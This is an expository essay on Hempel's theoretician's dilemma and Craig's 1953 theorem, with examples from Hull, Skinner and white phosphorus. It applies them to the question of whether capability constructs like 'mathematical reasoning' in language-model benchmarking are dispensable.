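# The theoretician's dilemma and whether latent capability constructs are dispensable

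## Observable and theoretical terms, from Hull and Skinner to AI benchmarks

The theoretician's dilemma is a puzzle in the philosophy of science about terms for things that nobody observes directly, such as "electron", "gravitational field" or "thirst". Scientists use these terms to get from one set of observations to another, such as from where the planets were last night to where they will be next week, or from how long a rat has gone without water to how much it will drink. If the unobserved things serve only to link observations, why not link the observations directly and leave the unobserved things out? Hempel (1958) named the puzzle in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*.

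Carl Hempel (1905–1997) was a German-born philosopher who had studied with several of the logical positivists, a group that wanted to tie every meaningful claim about the world to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* describes him as perhaps their most astute critic. He took his examples from physics and the psychology of his day, but the puzzle has since come back in artificial intelligence research. Researchers give language models test questions and credit them with abilities such as "mathematical reasoning" or "legal reasoning", but they observe only the scores. If someone can predict a score from the amount of computing that went into the model, or from the model's scores on other tests, it's fair to ask what positing the ability adds.

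### Two vocabularies

Hempel divides the vocabulary of a science into observational and theoretical terms. People can settle whether an observational term applies by direct observation or by an agreed measuring procedure. His examples include instrument readings, colour changes in a chemical reaction, and a subject's overt behaviour under specified conditions. A theoretical term stands for something that people don't observe directly but that a theory introduces to explain what they do observe. Examples include mass, thirst, electric fields and Freud's superego.

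A young science tends to state its laws in observational terms. "Iron rusts in damp air" is one such law, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion are more precise examples. Newton's mechanics later introduced gravitational force, which lets one derive Kepler's laws to a good approximation. Hempel found it remarkable that science had made its greatest advances through laws about unobservable things, when its aim had always been to bring order to observable ones.

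The boundary between observational and theoretical terms is vague, as an example from Hempel shows. The psychologist William Verplanck had complained that some of the terms in which B. F. Skinner recorded his data were really theoretical. Verplanck then conjectured that anyone who worked with Skinner and read the records alongside him would learn to make the same distinctions, and that some of the suspect terms would then count as observational. So a term can change class because people have had practice with it. Hempel did not try to sharpen the boundary, because he thought his questions did not depend on precisely where it lies. That seems right. Wherever one draws the line, some terms will count as theoretical, and one can ask what they contribute as long as the line stays fixed throughout the argument.

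### Specific gravity, introduced and removed

Hempel's illustration begins with the familiar generalization that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it. This is a poor law because it covers only two materials and one liquid, and because it is false, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron sphere of the right dimensions floats.

The repair is to bring in a new quantity, specific gravity, which Hempel defines as a body's weight divided by its volume:

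s(x) = w(x) / v(x)

Weight and volume count as observational because there are agreed procedures for measuring them. Specific gravity is less directly measurable, and Hempel classes it as theoretical to keep his example simple. With it he can state a much better law: a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This law holds for any solid and any liquid, and it correctly predicts what the hollow sphere does.

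Suppose the sphere weighs 600 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, including the hollow, and that 1,000 cubic centimetres of water weigh 1,000 grams. These four measurements are all in observational terms. The definition turns them into specific gravities of 0.6 for the sphere and 1.0 for the water. Since the sphere's is lower, it follows from the law that the sphere floats, which anyone can check by looking. The reasoning goes from some observables to others by way of a theoretical quantity, and Hempel calls this middle part a theoretical detour.

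But the law can be stated without the theoretical term "specific gravity." Since specific gravity is defined as weight divided by volume, one can replace the term with its definition wherever it occurs. The law then states that a solid body floats on a liquid if its weight divided by its volume is less than the same quotient for the liquid. This version gives the same prediction from the same four measurements, and it has the same scope and exceptions as the original.

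Specific gravity is easy to remove from the law because it has an explicit definition in observational terms, which can simply replace it. Few theoretical terms have such a definition, and Hempel went on to ask whether theoretical terms can be removed in general. A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 seemed to show that they can. Even without the term "specific gravity", the new law still divides weight by volume, so it keeps the discovery that this ratio, rather than weight alone or the kind of material, determines what floats.

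### Hull's equations and Skinner's chain

Psychologists encountered the same problem before Hempel did. In 1913 John B. Watson proclaimed behaviourism, under which psychology would predict and control behaviour instead of exploring subjective experience. This left open how behaviourists should treat things such as hunger, habit and anger, which seem to cause behaviour but which experimenters don't see.

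Clark Hull, one of the leading behaviourists of the 1930s and 1940s, wanted to write the laws of behaviour as mathematics. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) quotes his conviction, formed around 1930, that a moderate number of ordinary equations would express psychology's primary laws. His equations used intervening variables, which are unobserved quantities that the theorist places between the conditions acting on an animal and its response. In 1943 Hull himself asked why, given a secure chain of equations from the observable conditions to the observable response, a theorist should "use several equations where one would do".

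Let S be the stimulus, A the intervening variable (Hull used anger as an example) and R the response. Anger depends on the stimulus, A = f(S), and the response depends on anger, R = g(A). Substituting the first equation into the second gives R = g(f(S)), which does not contain A.

Hull was defending theoretical terms when he asked the question that Hempel quotes as a challenge to them, though the question is a challenge when read by itself. Smith (1983), in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism*, describes the 1943 paper as a defence of intervening variables against the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who at the time claimed to avoid them. They disagreed partly about how tightly unobserved quantities are linked to observed ones. Brunswik held that laws of behaviour can only be probabilistic, while Hull held that they are exact and that the scatter in the data comes from imprecise measurement. Hull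 considered an unobserved quantity legitimate because equations fix its relation to observed quantities at both ends. Smith points out that if these links are only probable, they compensate less for the fact that the quantity can't be observed.

Skinner, by contrast, made the challenge in earnest in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online. In his example, depriving an animal of water makes it thirsty, and thirst makes it drink. If deprivation determines thirst by a law, and thirst determines drinking by a law, then a law must also connect deprivation directly to drinking. A psychologist may as well look for that law and avoid what Skinner calls "tiresome and exhausting digressions".

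Skinner argued that the middle link, an inner state such as thirst, adds nothing to explanation, prediction or control. If we infer that an animal is thirsty because it drinks, then thirst does not explain the drinking. If we infer it because the animal has had no water for a long time, we can predict the drinking from the deprivation alone. An instruction to make the animal thirsty is useless without a method, such as withholding water or feeding it salt. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought them irrelevant to an analysis that relates behaviour to outside conditions. In an essay excerpted from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (1999), he added that theories about intervening steps often discourage people from looking for the variables they could manipulate.

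Skinner is harshest on explanations that appeal to abilities. He argues that saying a man plays the piano well because of his musical ability, or behaves brilliantly because of his intelligence, describes one set of facts twice. Because the second description sounds like a cause, people may stop looking for the actual cause.

Skinner conceded that independent information about the middle link, thirst, would let a psychologist predict drinking without knowing the animal's history. He even considered such information preferable, because thirst is a present condition while the deprivation may lie far in the past. He set this aside because such information was "seldom, if ever, available". That objection rests on the laboratory methods of 1953 rather than on logic, so it may not apply to a computer program, whose developers can read and alter every number inside it.

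### From compute to capability to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model with a high score on mathematics problems gets credit for being able to reason mathematically.

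Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chart in Kearns's thesis shows it growing tenfold roughly every 1.2 years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Before that, a tenfold rise took about five years. As compute, model size and the amount of training text increase in the right proportions, a language model's text predictions improve smoothly and regularly, so the first link of the chain is something like a law.

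A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that accounts for correlations among observed ones. If language models that do well on an algebra test also tend to do well on a geometry test, a statistician can posit a single hidden quantity that raises both scores. A latent capability construct is an ability that people ascribe to an AI model to explain its scores on several tasks. "Construct" is the psychologists' word for a trait, such as extraversion, that a test can measure only indirectly. A latent variable differs from a latent capability construct because it is a term in an equation, and it can fit the scores very well without being an ability of any kind.

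The chain runs from training compute to capability to score. Kearns argues for this arrangement, in which a model's scale informs the estimate of its capabilities, and the capabilities then account for its observed scores, allowing for measurement error. A direct predictor instead goes from observed quantities, either compute or scores on other benchmarks, to a benchmark score with no capability term in between. It leaves "mathematical reasoning" out of the chain, as Skinner left out thirst.

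Training compute, model size and benchmark scores will count as observational terms here, and capabilities as theoretical ones. Classifying scores as observational is open to question. Kearns collects evidence that paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift results drastically. The choice of metric can decide whether an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Some answer keys contain mistakes, and some models were trained on the test questions. A score reported as "72 per cent on the mathematics benchmark" is therefore incomplete without the wording of the prompts and the grading rules. Once those are fixed, two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and expect to agree closely, and agreement between observers is what Hempel wanted from an observational term.

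Kearns takes these defects as a reason to care about capabilities. Users want to know whether a system can do mathematics because they may let it file their taxes, and its result on one flawed test matters to them only as evidence of that ability. Skinner considered a similar objection, that his subject might refuse the water because he suspects poison. He thought this meant only that the psychologist has more outside variables to take into account. Prompt wording and exposure to the test questions are outside variables too, and a correctly filed tax return is as observable as a benchmark score. So the unreliability of scores doesn't settle whether anyone needs the middle link.

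One can't settle it by definition either, declaring that "mathematical reasoning" is shorthand for passing a certain test, as specific gravity is shorthand for a quotient. Philosophers tried this with words like "magnetic", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it failed. Suppose "magnetic" means that if a small iron object is near a thing, the object moves toward it. In standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a brown cow that has never been near any iron counts as magnetic. By the same reasoning, a language model that nobody has tested counts as good at mathematics. Hempel followed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in a more modest approach, which fixes the meaning of the word only for things that undergo the test. On this approach, if a model takes test T, it has the ability if and only if it passes. If we add a second test, U,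 on the same terms, the two statements together imply that any model taking both will pass T exactly when it passes U. That prediction could easily be false, so anyone who defines one ability by two benchmarks is making an empirical claim about models.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at test design. Most of the capabilities that researchers target have no straightforward translation into a benchmark, and are theoretical properties that researchers have to infer from scores. If that is right, capability constructs are theoretical terms in the full sense, and Hempel's question applies to them in two parts. The first, about prediction, is whether positing a capability improves a forecast of a model's scores once compute and the other scores are known. The second, about explanation, is whether saying that a model solved a problem because it can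 reason gives a cause or only describes the solving twice, as Skinner said of the pianist's musical ability.

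## Craig's theorem and how it removes theoretical terms (1953)

Most theoretical terms, including "mathematical reasoning", lack an explicit definition like that of specific gravity, so we can't simply replace them with observational expressions. In 1953 William Craig published a three-page paper with a method that doesn't need such definitions. It collects everything the theory implies in purely observational terms and turns that collection into a separate theory.

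Craig wrote about formal systems in general and used science only as an example. Matos (2014) reproduces the passage in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?* If a system expresses part of a natural science, and some of its terms refer to things regarded as "observable", then another system exists that has only those terms and whose theorems are exactly the original theorems about observables. Hempel built his dilemma on this application.

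### Listing and deciding

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of sentences that includes everything its members imply. Axioms are sentences of the theory from which all the rest follow. Putnam notes in *Craig's theorem* (1979) that every theory has infinitely many alternative sets of axioms, including the trivial set containing every sentence of the theory. Having axioms is therefore not enough; people also need to be able to recognize them, because otherwise nobody could check whether a supposed proof starts from axioms.

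Craig's theorem connects two properties that a set of sentences can have. A set is listable, or "recursively enumerable", if some computer program, left running forever, eventually prints each of its members and prints nothing else. A set is decidable, or "recursive", if some program can take any sentence and report, after finitely many steps, whether it belongs to the set.

Every decidable set is listable, since a program can go through all possible sentences in order of length and print the ones that belong. But some listable sets are not decidable. If a listing program has run for a year without printing a certain sentence, it may still print it later, or it may never do so. The truths of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", form such a set. A program can list them by generating one proof after another, but no program can decide for every sentence whether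 a proof exists. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, prove this for the language of arithmetic, and the proof checker Lean accepts their proof.

Craig proved that if a program can list the theorems of a theory, then the theory has a decidable set of axioms. The converse is easier to see, because with decidable axioms a program can generate all sequences of sentences, keep the ones that are proofs, and print their last lines. Shoenfield therefore states the theorem as an equivalence in *Degrees of formal systems*: a theory is axiomatizable if and only if it is recursively enumerable.

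The theorem allows infinitely many axioms. The usual axioms of arithmetic are also infinite in number, because the principle of mathematical induction supplies a separate axiom for each formula, but a program can still recognize them all by their form.

### The proof

Start with a theory whose vocabulary contains both observational and theoretical terms, and let a program list its theorems. Each time a theorem comes up, the program checks whether it contains a theoretical term and, if so, discards it. What remains is a list of every consequence of the theory that contains only observational terms:

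F(0), F(1), F(2), F(3), …

These sentences make up the theory's observational content. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, describes this as a common answer to the question of what a theory implies about the observable world. The sentences can be listed, but there may be no procedure for deciding whether a given sentence is on the list, so declaring all of them axioms may not give a decidable set of axioms.

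Craig then replaces each sentence F(n) with n + 1 copies of itself joined by "and". F(0) stays as it is, F(1) becomes "F(1) and F(1)", and so on. The resulting sentences are the new axioms.

The new axioms have the same consequences as the old list, because each one joins copies of an old sentence with "and", and "A and A and A" is true exactly when A is true.

The new set is also decidable. Suppose we want to check whether "P and (P and P)" is an axiom, where P is a sentence with no "and" in it. As three copies of P, it is an axiom only if P is third on the list, so we run the listing program until it prints F(2) and compare that with P. The whole sentence also counts as one copy of itself, so we check whether it is F(0). It can't be divided into identical parts in any other way. Any sentence is finite and has only finitely many such divisions, so the procedure always ends with an answer.

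The number of copies in a sentence fixes how far down the list one has to look to check whether it is an axiom. There is no such limit for the original sentences. If P happens to be F(4,999), the axiom is the sentence with 5,000 copies of P, but someone who has only a single P cannot tell how long to wait for it to appear on the list. The two sets are logically equivalent, yet the set of axioms is always decidable, while the original set may not be. Putnam, in a passage that Matos reproduces, thought this extremely instructive.

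The proof works regardless of the theory's content. It needs only a language with infinitely many ways of saying the same thing, and Craig noted that renaming variables would serve as well as repeating sentences. *Enumeration Reducibility in Closure Spaces with Applications to Logic and Algebra* (2015) extends the theorem to groups and other mathematical structures, provided that any finite set of axioms can be replaced with a different but equivalent set. Without such redundancy the theorem can fail. Saitou and Noguchi have also checked the logical version in the proof assistant Lean, so the proof is beyond reasonable doubt, and the disputes are about how the theorem is used.

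### A capability that one can remove by hand

Consider a very small theory about language models:

1. Every model trained with more than X operations has capability C.
2. Every model with capability C passes test B.

"Trained with more than X operations" and "passes test B" are observational, and "has capability C" is theoretical. Together the two sentences imply that every model trained with more than X operations passes test B.

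Every observational consequence of the theory follows from this generalization alone. In any situation where the generalization is true, we can ascribe capability C to exactly the models above X. Both sentences of the theory are then true, and so is everything they imply. Ascribing C doesn't change any model's compute or test results, so the theory's observational consequences must already have been true in that situation.

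This is the shortcut that Skinner recommended for thirst, and finding it doesn't require a theorem. Craig's procedure gives a much worse result for the same theory. The listing program prints the generalization, but it also prints the equivalent sentence that every model which fails B was trained with X operations or fewer. It prints weaker claims, such as that if all models are above X then all of them pass, and logical truths, such as that every model either passes B or doesn't. If the generalization is the forty-first sentence printed, it enters the axioms as forty-one copies of itself, alongside infinitely many other axioms that add nothing to it. Hempel noted that the procedure never picks out a finite set of axioms, even where one exists, and he saw this as a drawback that comes with its universal applicability.

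### An ordering with no last member

In the second example there is no finite set to pick out. Let "precedes" be a theoretical term, and let the theory consist of three sentences:

1. Nothing precedes itself.
2. If x precedes y and y precedes z, then x precedes z.
3. Everything precedes something.

Logicians assume that at least one thing exists. The third sentence implies that this thing precedes something, which precedes something else, and so on without end. The second sentence implies that each thing in this chain precedes all the later ones. If the chain returned to an earlier member, that member would precede itself, which the first sentence forbids. So there must be infinitely many things.

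If we remove "precedes" and keep only identity, we can state only which things are the same and which are different. The theory implies that there are at least two things, at least three, and so on for every number n. Each of these claims is easy to write without the theoretical term. For instance, "there are at least two things" becomes "there is an x and a y, and x is not y".

No finite set of such sentences has the same content. If there were one, we could join its members into a single sentence S. S would imply "there are at least n things" for every n, so it would be false wherever there are only finitely many things. But S would also follow from the three ordering sentences, so it would be true wherever there are infinitely many things, because infinitely many things can always be arranged in an order of this kind. S would therefore follow from all the sentences "there are at least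 n things" taken together. Any proof of S from them would use only finitely many, the strongest being, say, "there are at least 50 things". In a world of exactly 50 things, all the premises of the proof would be true, so S would be true as well, which contradicts its being false wherever there are finitely many things. Ten Cate and Comer (2025) use nearly the same example, an ordering without end-points, in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* and point to the same kind of argument.

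So three sentences that use the theoretical relation "precedes" do what no finite number could do without it. By itself, this brevity is weak evidence that "precedes", or any other theoretical term, stands for something real. Kleene, Craig and Vaught showed that any listable theory that can only be true in infinite domains has a finite set of axioms in some larger vocabulary, with no new consequences in the old one. *On a question of Krajewski's* (2017) gives a proof. Kleene's construction uses the added terms to describe the theory's own sentences and to assert in a single statement that all its axioms are true. New terms can therefore shorten a theory whether or not they name anything in the world.

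There is also no general test for whether a theory is like the compute example or like the ordering. Hempel credits Craig with showing that no method can decide, for every theory, whether its observational consequences have a finite set of axioms. A result in *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) implies that the same difficulty arises even for theories that consist of one sentence. The short replacement for "capability C" was easy to find only because the theory was so simple.

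### Craig's other theorem

When logicians speak of Craig's theorem, they more often mean a different result, his interpolation theorem, published in 1957. Under this theorem, if one sentence implies another, the first also implies a third sentence that implies the second and contains only terms found in both. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", which implies "something big is a cat or a dog". The first sentence implies "there is a big cat", which implies the second and uses only the shared terms "big" and "cat".

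The two results came out of one project. Craig (2008) recalls in *The road to two theorems of logic* that he was trying to axiomatize the part of a theory that uses only some of its vocabulary. According to van Benthem, he began by looking for a single strongest consequence in the smaller vocabulary, a sentence that would imply all the others. The ordering example shows that there may be none. Interpolation was the next best result, since it supplies a suitable sentence for each implication separately. Replacing a whole theory in advance therefore requires the 1953 theorem instead.

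### What the method needs

Craig's procedure requires a theory stated in a formal language with a definite set of terms and rules of inference that a program can check. The program must also be able to distinguish observational terms from theoretical ones. This is a mild requirement, since one can split a finite vocabulary into two lists, wherever one draws the line.

The more important requirement is that the links between the two vocabularies be definite sentences, because a program can't derive anything from a vague one. Hempel knew of only one important kind of theory that would violate the theorem's conditions, and he took it from the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had written in 1942 that the rules connecting a theory's idealized objects with real ones are always somewhat vague and can never be part of the theory itself. If Wald was right, there is no complete theory for the program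 to work on. Hempel replied that one can often express the vagueness in a definite rule, such as a statement of probability, and then the theorem applies.

Claims about the capabilities of language models usually look more like Wald's case. A researcher may say that a model with good legal reasoning should do well on a bar examination, without saying how good, how well or under what conditions. Until someone replaces this claim with a definite rule, perhaps one that gives the probability of a pass at each level of the ability, Craig's theorem doesn't show that "legal reasoning" is removable. This is hardly a point in favour of the term, because a claim too vague to yield observational consequences by formal rules is also hard to test.

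### Artificial and parasitic axioms

Craig did not recommend his axioms to scientists. In a 1956 article for philosophers, which Hempel quotes, he wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". People normally axiomatize a subject by choosing a few sentences from which they can derive the rest, but Craig's method includes every sentence, in some form, among the axioms. When specific gravity was removed, the ratio of weight to volume remained as a pattern, whereas a reader of Craig's axioms would find only true sentences repeated various numbers of times. Matos adds that the number of repetitions depends on the program that listed the sentences. Two people who list the same theory's theorems in different orders get different axioms, for reasons unrelated to the subject matter.

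The philosopher Hartry Field was just as dismissive, although in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) he himself tried to free physics from its apparent reference to numbers. Craig's method would have done that almost at once, since it works for mathematical terms as well as theoretical ones. But Field, quoted in Ketland's *Craig's Theorem*, said this would be "bizarre trickery", because the resulting theory does not explain the phenomena by a small number of basic principles. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* (1985), a Berkeley dissertation, supports him, arguing that on each of ten accounts of explanation the replacement can lose some of the original theory's explanatory power. Putnam and Bas van Fraassen went further and objected to the conception of science that makes the replacement look attractive.

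Another complaint is that the new theory depends on the old one. The listing program derives theorems from the original axioms, which include theoretical terms, and then discards most of those theorems. In his dictionary entry on the theorem, which Matos also reproduces, Simon Blackburn stresses that the method offers no way to dispense with theoretical terms while people are still designing the theory.

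This is a good objection to anyone who would advise scientists to stop using theoretical terms. It has less force against a sceptic who uses them for calculation but doesn't believe in what they stand for. As Ketland observes, Craig's axioms give the sceptic something definite to believe. But the sceptic runs into trouble when a prediction fails, for example when a model above X fails test B. Someone with the original theory knows that either the link from compute to capability or the link from capability to the test is wrong, and can look for other evidence about each. Someone with only Craig's axioms finds that infinitely many of them are now false and has no indication of which axioms should replace them. The obvious remedy is to revise the original theory and run the listing again.

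Neither complaint applies to a direct predictor that researchers fit to data. The equation relating training compute to a benchmark score can be one line long, and finding it requires no theory of capabilities. But Craig's theorem guarantees only an infinite set of axioms derived from an existing theory, not that such an equation exists.

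## Hempel's dilemma and his reasons for keeping theoretical terms (1958)

Hempel used Craig's theorem to make the case against theoretical terms as strong as he could, and then argued that the case fails. He started from Hull's question and Skinner's chain and gave them the form of a classical dilemma:

1. If the terms and principles of a theory serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
2. If they don't serve their purpose, they are surely unnecessary.
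3. Either they serve their purpose or they don't.

It follows that the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary. Hempel remarked that this agrees well with the views of extreme behaviourists, but the argument also applies to physics, where it would make "electron" and "gravitational field" as unnecessary as "thirst" in psychology.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep theoretical terms has to deny a premise. Nobody can deny that a term either serves its purpose or doesn't, and Hempel thought it just as obvious that science can do without terms that don't. The only premise left to deny is that a term that serves its purpose is also unnecessary, which he called the paradox of theorizing. Hull's equations and Skinner's causal chain make this premise plausible in particular cases, but neither man had an argument that covers every theory.

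### What Craig's theorem contributes

Hempel made the paradox precise with the notion of deductive systematization. A theory achieves this when the theory and one observation together imply a second observation that doesn't follow from the first alone.

Suppose a theory, combined with the observation that a certain model was trained with more than X operations, implies that the model passes test B. Then the theory alone implies the sentence "if this model was trained with more than X operations, it passes test B". That sentence contains no theoretical term, so it belongs to the theory's observational content. Someone who has only the observational content can combine the sentence with the observation and reach the same conclusion. The same reasoning applies to every other inference from some observations to others. The observational content permits no extra inferences, since all of it follows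 from the theory. Hempel therefore calls the theory and its observational content functionally equivalent, because they establish exactly the same deductive connections among observations.

This proof doesn't need Craig's theorem. But the observational content is normally an unwieldy infinite collection, and a defender of theoretical terms could object that nobody can use it as a theory. Craig's theorem answers the objection by giving the collection a decidable set of axioms. So if a theory's purpose is to connect observations deductively, the paradox of theorizing provably holds for any theory that people can state formally.

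Hempel accepted all this but rejected the assumption about purpose. He also wanted a theory to be economical, so that people can state and use it, and fruitful, leading researchers to new laws and new connections with observation. And he wanted it to support inductive systematization, in which the premises make a conclusion probable without logically implying it. His example is a boy who has never had measles and whose sister has it. If 92 per cent of people exposed in this way catch the disease, we can predict that he will probably fall ill.

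The dilemma is convincing only if a theory's "purpose" is left undefined, because one premise fails under a narrow definition and the other fails under a broad one. If the purpose is only to connect observations deductively, Craig's theorem shows that terms which serve it are replaceable, but terms that don't serve it may still be useful for something else. If the purpose includes everything scientists want from a theory, terms that don't serve it are unnecessary, but Craig's theorem no longer shows that the terms that do serve it are too.

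In his diagnosis, Hempel still treats whether theoretical terms are needed as a question that has an answer. Friedman (2008), in *Wissenschaftslogik*, sees this as a difference from Carnap, who wanted to use logic to dissolve such philosophical problems instead of solving them.

Some theoretical terms are dispensable, as the dilemma concludes. Hempel gives a mock theory of learning as an example. It connects the axioms of a non-Euclidean geometry, whose terms are left uninterpreted, to a few true generalizations about how animals learn, using the sentence "if these axioms hold, so do the generalizations about learning". This theory implies all the generalizations, and the derivation uses its geometrical terms. Yet one can delete the geometry and lose nothing. Any reason for keeping "white phosphorus" or "mathematical reasoning" should therefore not apply equally to "point" and "line" in this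 theory.

### The white phosphorus example

Hempel argued for the inductive use of theoretical terms with a small theory that he had deliberately oversimplified. It has two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C", and seven sentences:

1. White phosphorus smells like garlic.
2. It dissolves in turpentine.
3. It dissolves in vegetable oils.
4. It dissolves in ether.
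5. It burns the skin.
6. Anything with an ignition temperature of 30 °C bursts into flame in air that a thermometer shows to be warmer than that.
7. White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30 °C.

The five symptoms are necessary conditions for being white phosphorus, but the theory gives no sufficient condition. Other substances may have some of the symptoms, and the seven sentences don't rule out another substance having all five.

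This theory has no observational consequences except logical truths. Each of its seven sentences concerns only things that are white phosphorus or things that have an ignition temperature of 30 °C. If nothing has either property, all seven are true, whatever the pattern of smells, solubilities, burns and flames. The theory is thus compatible with everything that anyone could observe. Applying Craig's method to it yields a list of empty truths such as "everything either smells like garlic or doesn't".

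A chemist can nevertheless use the theory to make a prediction. She finds that a lump has all five symptoms and infers that it is probably white phosphorus. Sentence 7 then implies that its ignition temperature is 30 °C, and sentence 6 implies that it will burst into flame in warm air. The first inference is inductive and the other two are deductive. The prediction begins and ends with observations, but someone who has only Craig's replacement can't make it.

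The example also fits badly with the claim that terms that fail to serve their purpose are surely unnecessary. "White phosphorus" establishes no deductive connection among observations here, so it fails by the narrow standard, but it still seems useful.

### The same example with probabilities

Hempel gave no probabilities, so suppose that one object in a hundred is white phosphorus. White phosphorus always has all five symptoms and always bursts into flame in warm air. Other objects have each symptom with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, and burst into flame with probability 0.05.

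Of ten million objects, 100,000 are white phosphorus, and all of them have the five symptoms. Of the other 9.9 million, one in 100,000 has all five, or 99 objects. So 100,099 objects have all five symptoms. The 100,000 lumps of phosphorus will burst into flame, and so will about five of the other 99. The chance that an object with all five symptoms will burst into flame is 100,005 divided by 100,099, or about 0.999.

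The prediction becomes stronger with each symptom that the chemist finds, if she hasn't yet checked the others:

| Symptoms found | Chance of white phosphorus | Chance of flame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If she finds that one symptom is absent, the lump can't be white phosphorus, and the chance of flame falls to 0.05 no matter how many other symptoms it has.

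The theory's seven sentences permit a strong prediction, but these figures also depend heavily on the assumed frequencies. If only one object in a billion were white phosphorus, the sentences could all still be true, but the chance of flame given all five symptoms would be about 0.0501, hardly more than for any object that isn't phosphorus. The independence of the symptoms also matters, and Hempel said that part of the inference's strength comes from it. If the symptoms always occurred together in other substances, so that one object in ten had all five and the rest had none, finding all five would be no better evidence than finding one, and the chance of flame would be 0.137.

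### The prediction without the word "phosphorus"

We can now remove white phosphorus from the example and keep the prediction. An object either has or lacks each of the five symptoms, and it either bursts into flame or doesn't, which gives 64 possible combinations. For each combination, we record only the total number of objects that have it, counting phosphorus lumps and other objects together. The resulting table has no theoretical term, but it still shows that 100,005 of the 100,099 objects with all five symptoms burst into flame, so the chance of flame for such an object remains 0.999.

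This works for any theoretical terms and any probabilities. If we start with joint probabilities for observational and theoretical facts and sum over the theoretical ones, the probabilities for the observational facts don't change, so we can still make every prediction from observations to other observations.

The table does not follow from Hempel's seven sentences. But Craig's theorem also applies when a theory's links with observation are statements of probability, as Hempel pointed out in his reply to Wald. If we add the assumed frequencies to the phosphorus theory, it implies that an object with all five symptoms has a 0.999 probability of bursting into flame. That sentence contains only observational terms, so Craig's procedure keeps it. The original theory is therefore inductively superior to its replacement only when the probabilities are not part of the original theory.

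Thirty years later, in *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) gave a reason for leaving the probabilities used in inductive inferences outside a theory. He considers a metal bar to which iron filings cling. The bar is probably a magnet, but it may be lead covered with glue, or someone may have hidden a magnet under the table. He calls the step from such data to a theoretical hypothesis "inductive" or "theoretical" ascent. The theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often glue and hidden magnets mislead people, and he thought no scientific theory supplies such figures. By the same standard, a theory of phosphorus doesn't include the proportion of other substances that smell like garlic.

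Hempel now also thought that theories usually don't let us deduce one observation from others. If someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves side by side on threads, the halves should line up, but only if no strong magnetic field or air current disturbs them. He called such unstated assumptions provisoes and argued that people often can't express them without theoretical terms, such as "magnetic field". If he was right, the phosphorus theory is less unusual than it looks, and Craig's method would leave very little of many respectable theories.

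This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to replace a theory with its deductive consequences, but a smaller one for someone who learns the frequencies from experience. A chemist knows from experience, not from the theory of phosphorus, that other substances seldom smell like garlic. In a footnote to the 1958 essay, Hempel accepted Carnap's point that people can sometimes make inductive predictions from a finite set of cases without using any law. Someone who has watched several hundred lumps with all five symptoms catch fire can expect the next one to catch fire too, without having heard of phosphorus.

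### The dispute over inductive systematization

Philosophers argued about Hempel's claim for about fifteen years. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer, Raimo Tuomela and Ilkka Niiniluoto supported it in one form or another. Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposed it. In *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, Raatikainen reconstructs the main arguments and complains that later philosophers have almost universally forgotten them.

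Scheffler compared two theories that differ only in the sign of one prediction. In terms of Hempel's example, one theory is that white phosphorus smells like garlic and burns the skin, and the other is that it smells like garlic and does not burn the skin. If a lump smells like garlic, the first theory seems to give some reason to expect a burn, and the second some reason to expect none. But neither theory has observational consequences beyond logical truths, so if we replace each with its observational content, the replacements are logically equivalent and can't support opposite predictions. Scheffler directed the argument against Ramsey sentences, which replace each theoretical term with "there is some property such that...", but it works against Craig's method in the same way.

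Niiniluoto found a gap in this argument, although he was on Scheffler's side. The reasoning from smell to phosphorus to burn assumes that evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it, and that evidence for a hypothesis also supports whatever the hypothesis implies. Together, these two rules make anything evidence for anything else. For example, the hypothesis that this lump smells like garlic and it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow implies both the smell and the rain. The smell supports the hypothesis by the first rule, so by the second it also supports the prediction of rain.

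Each of the two usual standards of inductive support preserves one of the rules and breaks the other. If "support" means raising a hypothesis's probability, the smell supports the hypothesis about smell and rain but doesn't make rain more likely. If "support" means making a hypothesis highly probable, everything the hypothesis implies becomes at least as probable, but evidence needn't support a hypothesis that implies it. In the table above, for example, one symptom leaves the chance of phosphorus at 0.092. On the assumed figures, Hempel's five symptoms avoid this difficulty because together they make phosphorus almost certain, but Scheffler's single symptom does not.

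Niiniluoto's remedy was to ask in a single step how probable the burn is given both the smell and the theory, instead of treating the theoretical hypothesis as an intermediate step. A small calculation shows that this can work. An object may or may not be white phosphorus, smell like garlic, or burn the skin, which makes eight combinations, here given equal weight. Four include the smell, and two of those include a burn, so without a theory the chance of a burn given the smell is 1/2. The theory that white phosphorus has both symptoms excludes phosphorus that smells but doesn't burn. Two of the three remaining combinations with the smell include a burn, so the chance rises to 2/3. Under the rival theory it falls to 1/3.

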